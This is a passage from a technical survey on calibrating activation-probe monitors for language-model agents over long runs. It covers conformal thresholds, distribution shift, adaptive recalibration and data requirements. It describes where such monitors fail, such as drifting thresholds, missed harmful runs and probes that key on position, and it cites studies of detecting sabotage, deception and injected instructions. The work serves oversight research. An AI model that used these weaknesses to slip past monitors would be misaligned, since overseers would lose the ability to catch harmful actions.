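| False-alarm target | Splits with a joint threshold | Target held, joint rule | Target held, constant conformal | Target held, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
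| 15% | 7 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 7 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 8 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 7 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 10 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

In its main comparison, the paper reports 40–86% for the joint rule and 0–21% for the baselines, although the band reached 29% at one target. At a 10% target, the joint rule never returned a threshold, while the constant conformal threshold met the target in 50% of splits and the band in 36%.

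Much of the joint rule's advantage seems to come from setting a higher threshold. With a 20% target, it averaged 15.5% false alarms on the new tasks and detected 37% of failures early. The constant conformal threshold with a 10% target averaged 15.6% false alarms and detected 35% of failures early. A developer could get a similar result by giving the constant threshold a lower false-alarm target. The joint rule's percentages also look better because they exclude splits where the probe performs too badly to meet both targets.

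The band did not improve detection on familiar tasks. At a 10% target, it detected 34% of failures early, compared with 53% for the constant threshold, at nearly the same false-alarm rate. Each split had only 66 to 90 successful calibration runs, so noisy estimates of the mean and spread may have contributed to the gap. At a 50% target, the two methods detected 91% and 92%.

### What this evidence says about language-model probes

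The conformal guarantees apply to any score, but the measured benefits are harder to transfer to long sequences. *SAFE* and VLA-TuG read activations, but the robot model receives fresh images and the same instruction at every step, so its input doesn't grow during a run. Any drift in the scores reflects the progress of the task, so these experiments can't show how well a band corrects drift caused by token position.

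External verifiers often read a growing text, which is closer to monitoring a long conversation. But they score only a few reasoning steps or conversation turns, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of tokens a probe may score. The comparisons also use false-alarm budgets of up to 50%, while a safety probe may have a budget of 1%, which makes the tail of the score distribution much more important.

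In one robot simulator used by *SAFE*, successful runs stop when the task is done, while failed runs always continue to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would separate them perfectly, so *SAFE* compares runs of the same task at the same length when it computes AUROC. A probe could likewise score well on an agent benchmark with a step limit by detecting position.

A developer can check whether position matters by recording where each benign calibration run reaches its highest score. If the scores don't drift, and no stretch of the run is noisier than another, the maximum is equally likely to fall at any check. If more maxima fall late in the run than the number of late checks would predict, that is a reason to try a band. If the maxima are spread evenly but long runs still trigger too many alarms, a band won't help, and splitting the budget is the better option.

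## What happens when deployed runs differ from the calibration runs?

A conformal threshold keeps its false-alarm guarantee only while deployed benign runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. When they aren't, an operator can reweight the calibration runs, accept a looser bound, or adjust the threshold as reviewers find errors. Reweighting doesn't help with run lengths that are missing from the calibration set.

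### What exchangeability requires of long runs

Exchangeability needs to hold across whole runs, but not across the scores within a run, as *ConfGuard* (2026) also notes for a monitor of machine-maintenance agents. The calibration and deployed runs must have the same mix of lengths, tasks, tools and models, or at least mixes that give the same distribution of maximum scores per run.

Longer runs break this condition even if the scores don't drift. In the earlier example with independent, standard normal scores, the threshold of 3.71 gives a false alarm in 5% of runs with 500 checks, but in 40% of runs with 5,000 checks.

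New tools and tasks can break calibration at any sequence length. Gao's threshold for AgentDojo exceeded its 10% budget, and Podolinsky and colleagues' robot thresholds mostly missed their targets on unseen tasks. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates thresholds for language models' tool calls, found that violations under frozen thresholds increased with the distance between the old and new distributions. The paper's guarantee does not cover tool suites absent from calibration.

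Long contexts made by padding short prompts can match deployed runs in length but still differ from them in content. Suppose a developer sets the threshold of 3.71 on padded runs with 500 checks of neutral text. Real runs also have 500 checks, but 50 of them fall on error messages, where benign scores average 1 instead of 0. The per-run false-alarm rate then rises from 5% to 19%. The thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated instructions failed on real users' prompts for a similar reason.

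Model updates change the activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes on two models and then updated the models in twelve ways. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, but in only 0.8% to 3.3% after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Duan then used unlabelled text to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the AUROC criterion.

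Restoring a probe's ranking of prompts doesn't guarantee that its threshold will be correct. When Shire and Kim tried similar maps, one fitted by ridge regression left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons. A more constrained map, called Procrustes, did so in 13. Rescoring stored benign prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold worked much better, with average false-alarm rates between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in nine comparisons. The stored prompts need protection from tampering, though. When harmful prompts with very high scores made up 1% of the stored set, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

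Stored agent runs are a weaker reference than stored prompts because the old model wrote much of the text in the runs, and the new model may take different steps and call different tools. Rescoring the stored runs shows how the update changed the probe's response to the same text, but not how it changed the agent's behaviour.

Even a change in the settings used to run a model can make calibration less accurate. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the quantization and sampling temperature after calibration. In one test on eight small models, sets of candidate answers that should have included the right one 90% of the time did so 64% of the time on average. The scores were output probabilities, which temperature alters directly. Temperature can affect a probe only through the text an agent writes,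 since it doesn't change the activations on a given text.

Their simplest remedy is to calibrate a threshold under each setting and use the highest. For a probe, this keeps the false-alarm rate within budget under every one of those settings. The same method would work equally well for a list of tool suites. However, the probe detects less in settings where a lower threshold would have been enough.

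### Reweighting the calibration runs

Sometimes the mix of runs changes but each kind of run stays the same. Let x describe a run, for example by its length and type of task, and let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of such runs in calibration and in deployment. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration run by the ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

With M_i as the highest score in calibration run i, the threshold for a new run is the lowest τ for which

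(sum of w(x_i) over runs with M_i > τ + w(x_new)) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x_new)) ≤ α

If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule. Otherwise, the false-alarm rate is still at most α on average if benign runs with the same x have the same distribution of scores in calibration and deployment. A live monitor has no access to a run's final length, but it can use the largest weight the run might end up with, which can only raise the threshold.

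Reweighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller. A common estimate of the effective sample size, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) discusses, is

n_eff = (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n))² / (w(x_1)² + … + w(x_n)²)

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration runs are short and 10 are long, but half of deployed runs are long. Short runs get a weight of 0.56 and long runs a weight of 5, so the effective sample size is 36. A new long run adds 5 to the total weight of 100, so its share is 5/105, or 4.8%. With a 5% budget, its threshold has to be the highest calibration maximum. With a 1% budget, it has no finite threshold, although 100 unweighted runs would have allowed one.

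Guarantees that hold with high confidence can be more pessimistic than an estimate based on n_eff. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everyone else. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. But for the weights to average 1, that group must make up about one in 2,000 calibration examples, so n_eff is only about a sixth smaller than the calibration set.

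The operator has to estimate the weights. If there are only a few length groups, counting the runs in each is enough. With more features, the operator can train a classifier to distinguish calibration runs from deployed ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that weights estimated partly from the calibration runs can give a less variable result than the true weights, so estimation doesn't necessarily make the threshold less precise. However, the weights should compare benign deployed runs with benign calibration runs, and unlabelled traffic also contains some harmful runs.

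A threshold set only on benign runs needs no reweighting when the share of harmful runs changes, because its false-alarm rate stays the same as long as the benign runs themselves don't change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers reweighting for such label shifts.

Weighting can't correct for lengths missing from the calibration set. If no calibration run exceeds 100,000 tokens and some deployed runs do, p(x) is zero for those runs and the ratio is infinite. Each such run then gets all the weight when its threshold is computed, which makes the threshold infinite. A classifier might still return finite weights by treating the longest calibration runs as similar to the longer deployed ones, but there is no evidence in the data that they are. Suppose 10% of deployed benign runs are longer than any in the calibration set, and the threshold gives 5% false alarms on the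 rest. The overall false alarm rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%.

### A penalty for the distance between distributions

An operator who can't correct the difference may still be able to bound its effect. Let P and Q be the distributions of benign run maxima in calibration and deployment. Their total variation distance, d_TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For any threshold τ,

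Q(M > τ) ≤ P(M > τ) + d_TV(P, Q)

Averaging over calibration sets gives a false-alarm rate of at most α + d_TV(P, Q). *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) allows each calibration run to have its own distribution and a weight w_i, fixed in advance. For independent runs, the penalty becomes

2 × Σ_i w_i d_TV(M_i, M_new) / (1 + Σ_i w_i)

An operator can therefore reduce the penalty by giving less weight to calibration runs that probably differ more from current ones, such as last year's.

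These bounds are often too loose for a strict false-alarm budget. If benign maxima follow a standard normal distribution in calibration and their mean rises by 0.5 in deployment, the total variation distance is 0.20. With a 1% budget, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 21%, although the actual rate is 3.4%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, gives a tighter bound in some cases because it depends only on events of the form M ≤ τ, which are the ones that matter for a threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) shows that it can give a useful guarantee when the total variation bound does not. For example, if deployed scores are rounded to two decimals and calibration scores are not, the total variation distance is 1, but for standard normal scores the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only about 0.002. In the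 example with the shifted mean, the two distances are equal, so the bound doesn't improve.

Knowing how far individual scores can move helps more. If no benign maximum rises by more than 0.5, only runs within 0.5 of the threshold can become false alarms. This gives a bound of 3.4% in the same example. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which uses hidden representations to detect machine-written text, has an error bound with a similar term for the share of scores near the threshold.

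All these distances are hard to measure in deployment. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes total variation as impractical to estimate without the densities and derives bounds that use unlabelled data instead. A probe's unlabelled runs include harmful ones, so the measured distance grows when harmful runs become more common, even if the scores on benign runs stay the same.

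### Moving the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) makes no assumption about how deployed runs relate to the calibration runs. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced it for prediction sets, but the same rule can control false alarms. Let t count benign runs, and let err_t be 1 if run t raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The monitor sets the threshold for run t using a working budget α_t, which starts at α and changes after each run:

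α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

A false alarm lowers the working budget, which raises the threshold. A benign run without an alarm raises the budget by a much smaller amount, which lowers the threshold. The step size γ controls how fast the threshold changes.

Adding up the updates over T benign runs gives

average of err_t = α + (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

When the working budget α_t reaches zero or below, the threshold is infinite and no false alarm can lower the budget further, so it can't fall below −γ. The average false-alarm rate over T runs is therefore at most α + (α + γ)/(γT). With α and γ both at 1%, this allows at most 12 false alarms in the first 1,000 benign runs, whatever their distribution. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states the guarantee in this general form and notes that it requires leaving α_t unclipped.

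ACI can meet this guarantee by preventing the monitor from raising alarms. With the same settings, a single false alarm lowers the working budget from 1% to 0.01%. If the threshold comes from 100 calibration runs, it stays infinite for the next 99 benign runs, and the monitor misses any harmful run in that period. With 1,000 calibration runs and γ = 0.1%, one false alarm only moves the threshold from the 10th-highest maximum to the 9th-highest, but the bound for these settings allows 21 false alarms in the first 1,000 benign runs. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version that adapts to changes in the size of the shift.

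### When reviewers see only the alarms

ACI requires labels for which runs were benign, but many operators review only runs that raised an alarm. Those reviews find every false alarm but don't show how many of the other runs were benign, so the operator has to guess the denominator of the false-alarm rate.

If harmful runs are rare, counting every unflagged run as benign barely affects the false alarm rate. The operator then controls false alarms as a share of benign runs plus missed harmful ones. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a 1% target means the probe flags at most about 1.001% of benign runs in the long term. The bigger problem is that reviewers never see the harmful runs the probe misses, so they can't tell whether the threshold has risen so high that the probe no longer detects anything.

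Methods for partial feedback address related problems. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) assumes that the system learns the true label only when its prediction set contains it, and that examples are independent draws from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) keeps the feedback assumption but does not require independent draws from one distribution.

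Random audits can show what alarm reviews miss. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that queries the true label on a random share of inputs and gets no feedback on the rest. Each queried label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that input, and dividing the results by the query probability makes the estimates unbiased. On prompts labelled by type of safety risk, the method queried about 5% of labels, and its prediction sets were only somewhat larger than those of ACI, which used every label.

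The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. For K candidate thresholds and T inputs, expected coverage can fall short of the chosen level by up to (2√(ln K) + 1) / T^(1/3). With 32 thresholds and the 8,584 ordinary prompts in the experiment, this maximum shortfall is 23 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 105 million inputs. Skalse and colleagues mention probes as a motivation but tested a small text classifier. There seem to be no published tests of weighted conformal prediction or ACI on activation-probe scores from long runs.

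### When conformal risk control can't certify a target

Some targets are out of reach for any threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies systems that either give an answer or withhold it, and that must keep the error rate among the given answers at or below α. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, and p the share of answers it gives. At most αp of all answers can be both given and wrong, and at most 1 − p can be withheld and wrong. Therefore μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which means

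p ≤ (1 − μ) / (1 − α)

With an error rate of 24% and a target of 10%, the system has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, no matter how good its confidence score is or how large its calibration set is.

The same limit applies to alarms if we treat each alarm as an answer and each false alarm as a wrong answer. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful and the operator wants at least half of all alarms to be real. Then μ = 0.999 and α = 0.5, so the monitor can flag at most 0.2% of runs. The limit applies to targets for the share of alarms that are false. A monitor can always meet a target for the share of benign runs that trigger an alarm by never raising an alarm.

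Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. At targets of up to 20%, the three methods certified between 51 and 80 of them, and none of these exceeded its target on test data from the same source. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, a fixed threshold missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Every new dataset had a base error rate of at least 40%, so the system would have had to withhold at least a third of its answers to meet the target.

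ACI also failed in 14 of 16 cases, at all seven step sizes, but this is weak evidence against it because the update rule, as printed, lowers the confidence threshold after an error, which makes the system answer more often. In several cases ACI withheld 5% of answers or fewer, and about half the answers it gave were wrong. A monitor given the true label of every answer, including withheld ones, always stayed within the target, but only by withholding everything. On easier data, that monitor gave 65% to 97% of answers and still stayed within the target.

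Kotte also proves that feedback only on the answers a system gives can't support a guarantee that holds at every moment under arbitrary shift, because the first answer might be wrong. Likewise, a monitor's first alarm might be false. ACI's guarantee doesn't contradict Kotte's result, because it covers a long-run average.

### Checks that need no labels

An operator can track the alarm rate without reviewing anything. If a share π of runs is harmful,

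alarm rate = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × detection rate

A rise can therefore come from a miscalibrated threshold or from more real cases. The table uses the running example's score distributions for whole runs, with the threshold at 2.33.

| Situation | Harmful runs | False-alarm rate | Alarm rate | Real alarms | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 7% | 0.00 |
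| Benign scores rise by 0.29 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 4% | 0.29 |
| Harm becomes 15 times as common | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 54% | 0.02 |

The alarm rate doubles in both cases, but reviewing 20 alarms would usually distinguish them. On average, about one of the 20 would be a truly harmful run after the rise in benign scores, compared with eleven after the rise in harm. The median score also helps, because a small share of harmful runs barely changes it. If the median stays the same while the 99th percentile rises, either harm has become more common or the benign scores have a heavier tail, and telling which requires labels.

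Tracking these quantiles separately for each range of positions shows where in a run the change occurs. Operators should also compare runs of similar length, because longer runs accumulate more false alarms.

Holding the alarm rate constant needs no labels either, but it hides real increases in harm. In the last row of the table, returning the alarm rate to 1.1% requires a threshold of about 2.84, which lowers the detection rate from 75% to 56% just as harm becomes more common. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a different rate, how often a system with an activation probe calls a larger model, and assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution. An operator could recalibrate that rate on recent traffic to keep costs stable.

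Benign examples of known origin avoid this confusion. After each model update, Shire and Kim estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on stored benign prompts. In their first set of updates, this estimate flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores caught more of these large changes but cleared only 54% of the other cases, because it reacts to any change in the distribution. A check based on AUROC caught 2% of the large changes.

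## How much long-context data does each remedy need?

Layer-norm-aware probing needs no long runs. Standardizing a probe's score takes roughly 100 to 400 benign runs for each band of positions. Setting a threshold for 1% false alarms takes at least 99 benign runs, or 299 to be 95% confident of staying within that rate. Full whitening takes tens of thousands of independent activations. Adding runs helps much more than adding tokens from the same runs.

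Verified benign runs are enough to set a false-alarm rate, but measuring how many harmful runs the probe catches also requires long runs that contain the target behaviour. The table assumes a linear probe on activations with 4,096 coordinates and a false-alarm target of 1%.

| Remedy | Kind of long runs | Number needed | What the data buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm-aware probing | None | 0 | – |
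| Whitening, all directions | Unlabelled | About 41,000 independent activations | A covariance matrix that includes late movement |
| Whitening, 15 fixed directions | Unlabelled | About 400 runs | The same, for those directions only |
| Standardizing the score | Verified benign | 100 to 400 runs that reach each band | Mean and spread of benign scores in each band |
| Conformal threshold | Verified benign | At least 99 runs | A per-run rate of at most 1% on average |
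| Threshold with 95% confidence | Verified benign | At least 299 runs | A 1% limit that probably holds for this calibration set |
| Separate threshold for each length group | Verified benign | At least 99 or 299 runs per group | The same limit within each group |
| Density model for each step | Both classes | Unclear; 100 runs gave noisy results | A score that uses the whole history |
| Training the probe on long runs | Both classes | Unknown | New weights |

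### Corrections that need no long runs

Layer normalization needs no long-context data to fit, because it uses only the coordinates of the activation being normalized. A developer still needs some unlabelled long runs to check whether activation norms drift. If norms vary by 12.5%, as Aparin and Gaintseva measured for one Llama model, 100 runs give the average norm late in a run to within about 2.5%.

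Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use another correction that needs no reference runs. After each of an agent's tool calls, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then take the difference between the two scores, which cancels anything the context adds equally to both. In the running example, where late scores are 1.2 times the early ones plus 0.5, this would remove the 0.5 but leave the factor of 1.2. The method adds computation at every check and works only for probes that read such an answer. Long episodes in one benchmark still produced false positives unless the question was specific.

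### From an error in the mean to an error in the false-alarm rate

Suppose benign scores in one band of positions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A developer estimates their mean from n independent runs, taking one score from each, so the standard error is 1/√n. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the threshold is too low by the same amount. At a 1% target, the false-alarm rate becomes

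1 − Φ(2.33 − 1/√n)

This is 1.7% with 25 runs and 1.1% with 400.

The developer also has to estimate the standard deviation, and at a strict target that error matters more. Its standard error is about 1/√(2n), and the threshold multiplies it by 2.33. The threshold's total standard error is therefore

√(1/n + 2.33²/(2n)) ≈ 1.93/√n

| Independent runs in the band | False alarms, mean one standard error too low | False alarms, threshold one standard error too low |
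|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 400 | 1.1% | 1.3% |

About one estimate in six is at least one standard error too low, so a table with twenty bands would have about three such estimates. Estimates for the last bands are the least reliable because few runs reach them. If one run in 16 gets that far, a collection of 400 runs provides only 25 for those bands.

Centring all 4,096 coordinates takes no more runs than centring the score. Errors in the coordinate means affect the score only through their combined component along w, whose standard error is again the score's standard deviation divided by √n.

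### Why extra tokens from the same runs add little

A band from position 65,536 to 131,071 contains 65,536 tokens of every run that passes through it. Using all of them does reduce the error in the mean, but only down to a limit. Let m be the number of scores from each run, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two scores from the same run. The sum of one run's scores has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

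(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. Dividing the total number of scores by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would estimate the mean equally well.

With ρ = 0.1, 25 runs with 100 tokens each have a design effect of 10.9, so their 2,500 scores are equivalent to about 229 independent ones. Taking 10,000 tokens from each run gives 250,000 scores but raises the effective sample size only to about 250. Taking 100 tokens from each of 100 runs raises it to 917. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of runs divided by ρ, however many tokens each run has.

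This limit exists only if distant tokens in a run stay correlated. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the correlation between activations at different distances in five language models. The correlation fell with distance but levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation. It levelled off at a higher value in deeper layers, which suggests that tokens from one run are more redundant for a probe in a late layer. The measure averages over all directions, so a particular probe's scores could be more or less correlated.

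A developer can estimate the error without knowing ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations within each cluster to the usual variance. If scores within a run are perfectly correlated, each run counts as one observation. When runs have equal length, a developer can simply average the scores in each run and estimate the error from the spread of those averages.

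The design effect matters for labelled data too. In the calibration set of *ScopeJudge* (2026), five graders labelled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 agent runs. If ρ = 0.1, and using the average of 49 calls per run, these labels carry about as much information as 840 independent ones. The true number would be lower, since the runs range from 6 to 170 calls and the longest runs contribute the most redundant labels. *ScopeJudge* describes its roughly 380 violations as enough for stable estimates of how many a monitor catches, but those violations come from at most 100 runs.

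Repeating a task doesn't get around the limit either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Agent runs probably vary more than repeated judgments, but ten attempts at one task still share its instructions and tools.

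### Covariance estimates for whitening

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer samples than coordinates, the estimated matrix lacks full rank, as *The Masked Sample Covariance Estimator* (2011) notes. One activation from each of 400 runs gives an estimate with zero variance in at least 3,697 directions, where whitening would divide by zero.

With slightly more samples than coordinates, the matrix is invertible but still inaccurate. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues estimated from n independent activations range from about (1 − √(4096/n))² to (1 + √(4096/n))². With ten activations per coordinate, or 40,960 in total, the range is 0.47 to 1.73. Narrowing it to 0.81 to 1.21 takes about 410,000 activations. Sampling many tokens per run helps to estimate how activations vary within runs, but the variation between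 runs has to be estimated from the run averages, and each run provides only one.

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which may reduce the data needed to estimate their covariance. The effective rank of a covariance matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest. According to *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010), the sample size needed for a given error grows with the effective rank times the logarithm of the dimension. If the k-th largest eigenvalue is 1/k, the effective rank is 8.9.

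However, that result measures error relative to the largest eigenvalue, while whitening divides by the small ones. An error of 0.1 hardly matters in a direction with variance 1, but it is a hundred times the true value in a direction with variance 0.001.

Truncation reduces the amount of long-context data needed by dropping those directions. Keeping 15, as Rachmil and colleagues did, leaves 120 distinct covariance entries to estimate. If a developer fixes the 15 directions in advance, the variances estimated from 400 runs within the space they span will be between about 0.65 and 1.42 times the true values. The developer can get the directions from short texts, which are plentiful, but the whitening then ignores any movement of the activations along the other 4,081 directions late in a sequence.

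Shrinkage also reduces the amount of data needed, but keeps every direction. If a developer adds 0.01 to each eigenvalue λ before inverting, the sum of λ/(λ + 0.01) measures how many directions they still have to estimate from the data. When the k-th eigenvalue is 1/k, this sum is about 370, compared with 4,096 without shrinkage. A few thousand independent activations may then be enough.

### Minimum numbers of runs for a threshold

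Calibrating a threshold on run maxima doesn't require estimating means or covariances, but the number of runs required, n, depends strongly on the false-alarm budget, α. To keep the false-alarm rate within α on average, 1/(n + 1) must be at most α. To keep it within α with 95% confidence, (1 − α)ⁿ must be at most 5%, which follows from the Beta bound.

| False-alarm budget | Average guarantee | 95% confidence | 95% confidence, with one calibration run above the threshold |
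|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The first two columns of run counts are minimums. With that few runs, the developer must set the threshold at the highest calibration maximum, so one unusual or mislabelled run can determine it. With the larger numbers in the last column, the developer can use the second-highest maximum instead.

The same formula applies to safety tests of language models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs 299 clean trials to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers with 95% confidence. Kaur also stresses that the trials must be approximately independent.

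A developer with 299 runs must still choose between the two guarantees. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which detects groups of agents jointly scouting a network, calibrates on 299 independent benign traffic streams with a 1% target. It sets the threshold at the third-highest of the streams' maximum scores, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on average but leaves about a 42% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%. Using the highest maximum would reduce that chance to just under 5%, but the average rate would be only 0.33%, so the monitor would miss more attacks. The paper's guarantee covers only streams of comparable length.

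More runs recover some of the lost detection. With 1,000 runs, the threshold can be set at the fifth-highest maximum and still meet the 95% guarantee, which gives an average false-positive rate of 0.5%. If benign maxima follow a standard normal distribution and harmful ones have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, detection is roughly 61% with 299 runs and 66% with 1,000. A threshold with a false-positive rate of exactly 1% would detect 75%.

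Setting a separate threshold for each run-length group multiplies the number of runs needed. With six groups at 1%, the developer needs 594 runs in total for the average guarantee and 1,794 for 95% confidence in each group. For 95% confidence in all six at once, the developer needs 477 runs per group, or 2,862 in total, if the 5% tolerance is divided equally among the groups.

The long groups are the hardest to fill. If 5% of benign runs pass 500,000 tokens, a developer would have to sample about 6,000 runs to find 299 of them. Those 299 alone would contain at least 149.5 million tokens.

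When one budget is split among bands of positions, the same runs can serve every band, because a run that reaches the last band also counts for every earlier one. But with five bands and a total budget of 5%, each band gets only 1%, so the average guarantee needs 99 runs that reach the last band. Five length groups with a budget of 5% each need 95 runs in total, and only 19 of those must be in the longest group.

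Existing datasets are too small for the stricter targets. Kramár and colleagues built 1,014 benign long prompts in all, enough for a 1% threshold with 95% confidence but only about a third of the 2,995 required at 0.1%. Gao's browser agent had too few task templates even for a 10% threshold. One industrial dataset used by *ConfGuard* has only two complete machine histories, and a 5% target needs 19. The false-alarm rate over the many time windows in those two histories was 7.5%, but the monitor could not guarantee a rate for new histories.

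Standardization can produce a threshold from 25 runs, which is too few for a conformal method with a 1% budget. But it requires assuming that the shape of the score distribution stays the same along the run.

Verifying that runs are benign may take more work than producing them. The *ScopeJudge* graders checked whether each tool call stayed within the agent's permitted scope, and agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.50 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. *ScopeJudge* calls it infeasible to have several experts label every call in thousands of runs. In addition, only runs without any violation can be used to calibrate per-run false alarms.

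### Harmful runs for measuring detection

If a probe detects 75% of harmful runs, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 13 percentage points with 40 independent harmful runs and 4 points with 436. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases for the test with injected instructions, but the test produced 38. Even so, zero detections in 38 cases means the detection rate is probably below 8%.

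Padding short attacks with neutral text produces more harmful runs but no new attacks. Kramár and colleagues generated 2,147 long attack prompts this way, but 1,711 contained requests that also appeared in the probe's short training data. That left 436 for testing the probe on requests it wasn't trained on. Those 436 provide less information than 436 independent cases would if the same request appears at several places in the surrounding code.

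Methods that model both classes need harmful runs even to set the alarm rule. Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on mathematics problems with different amounts of calibration data, using 5,000 runs in total. Average false-alarm and detection rates barely changed, but with only 100 labelled runs both rates varied more from one sample to the next, because the method has to estimate its density ratios from part of that data.

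### Training with a handful of harmful examples

A developer retraining the probe on long runs will usually have many benign runs and very few harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this imbalance. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to recognize spam emails, using 1,750 negative examples, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize dishonest answers, using 340. They compared these with probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

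The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives. Detection is measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Test data | Change in AUROC, 1–10 positives | Change in detection, 1–10 positives | Change in AUROC, 50–150 positives | Change in detection, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
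| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest. But they lowered detection when probes trained on emails were used on text messages, so they could also hurt a probe that is trained on one kind of run and deployed on another.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised detection by an average of 10.4 points for the five best designs, about as much as doubling the real examples. Using ten or twenty times as many made performance worse, and some of the generated emails were very similar.

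The study leaves the long-context question open because it did not vary sequence length. It also used a single layer per model, and spam is an easy concept for a language model. The test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives, but real monitoring has few positives, so most alarms could be false even at a 1% false-alarm rate. Picking the five best designs by their results may also exaggerate the gains.

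With this approach, the probe can also learn that long runs are benign if the few harmful examples are short and the thousands of benign ones are long. It would then raise few false alarms late in a run but miss the attacks there. Hollinsworth and colleagues control for length and message count in their training set of 163,016 transcripts, which has equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples.

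Their probes detected sabotage in long agent runs better as the number of training transcripts grew, up to 153,000. Most of those transcripts came from existing datasets with an added question and answer, so data from other settings helps, but it may not replace long examples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), linear probes trained on short answers improved with more data. When tested on long answers, though, they stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind probes trained on them, at every training-set size. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short ones. Training on long inputs therefore has an advantage to weigh against the 22-fold cost that Kramár and colleagues reported.

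### A head-to-head test

No published study seems to compare these remedies as the amount of long-context data grows. Kramár and colleagues compared probes trained with and without long prompts, but they used a single data size and did not include position-wise standardization or whitening.

1. **Fix the probe.** Train one linear probe on short texts, then freeze its weights, layer and aggregation rule. Whitening leaves a frozen probe's scores unchanged, so it needs a second probe, trained on the same short texts in whitened coordinates.
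2. **Match the runs.** Give every remedy the same 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 benign long runs, each from a different task. Repeat this with many random draws, because a remedy that works on average may fail badly on an unlucky sample. A remedy that also recalibrates its threshold has to do so within the same allowance.
3. **Count false alarms by length.** Use separate benign runs for testing, and report the per-run false-alarm rate at each length as well as overall.
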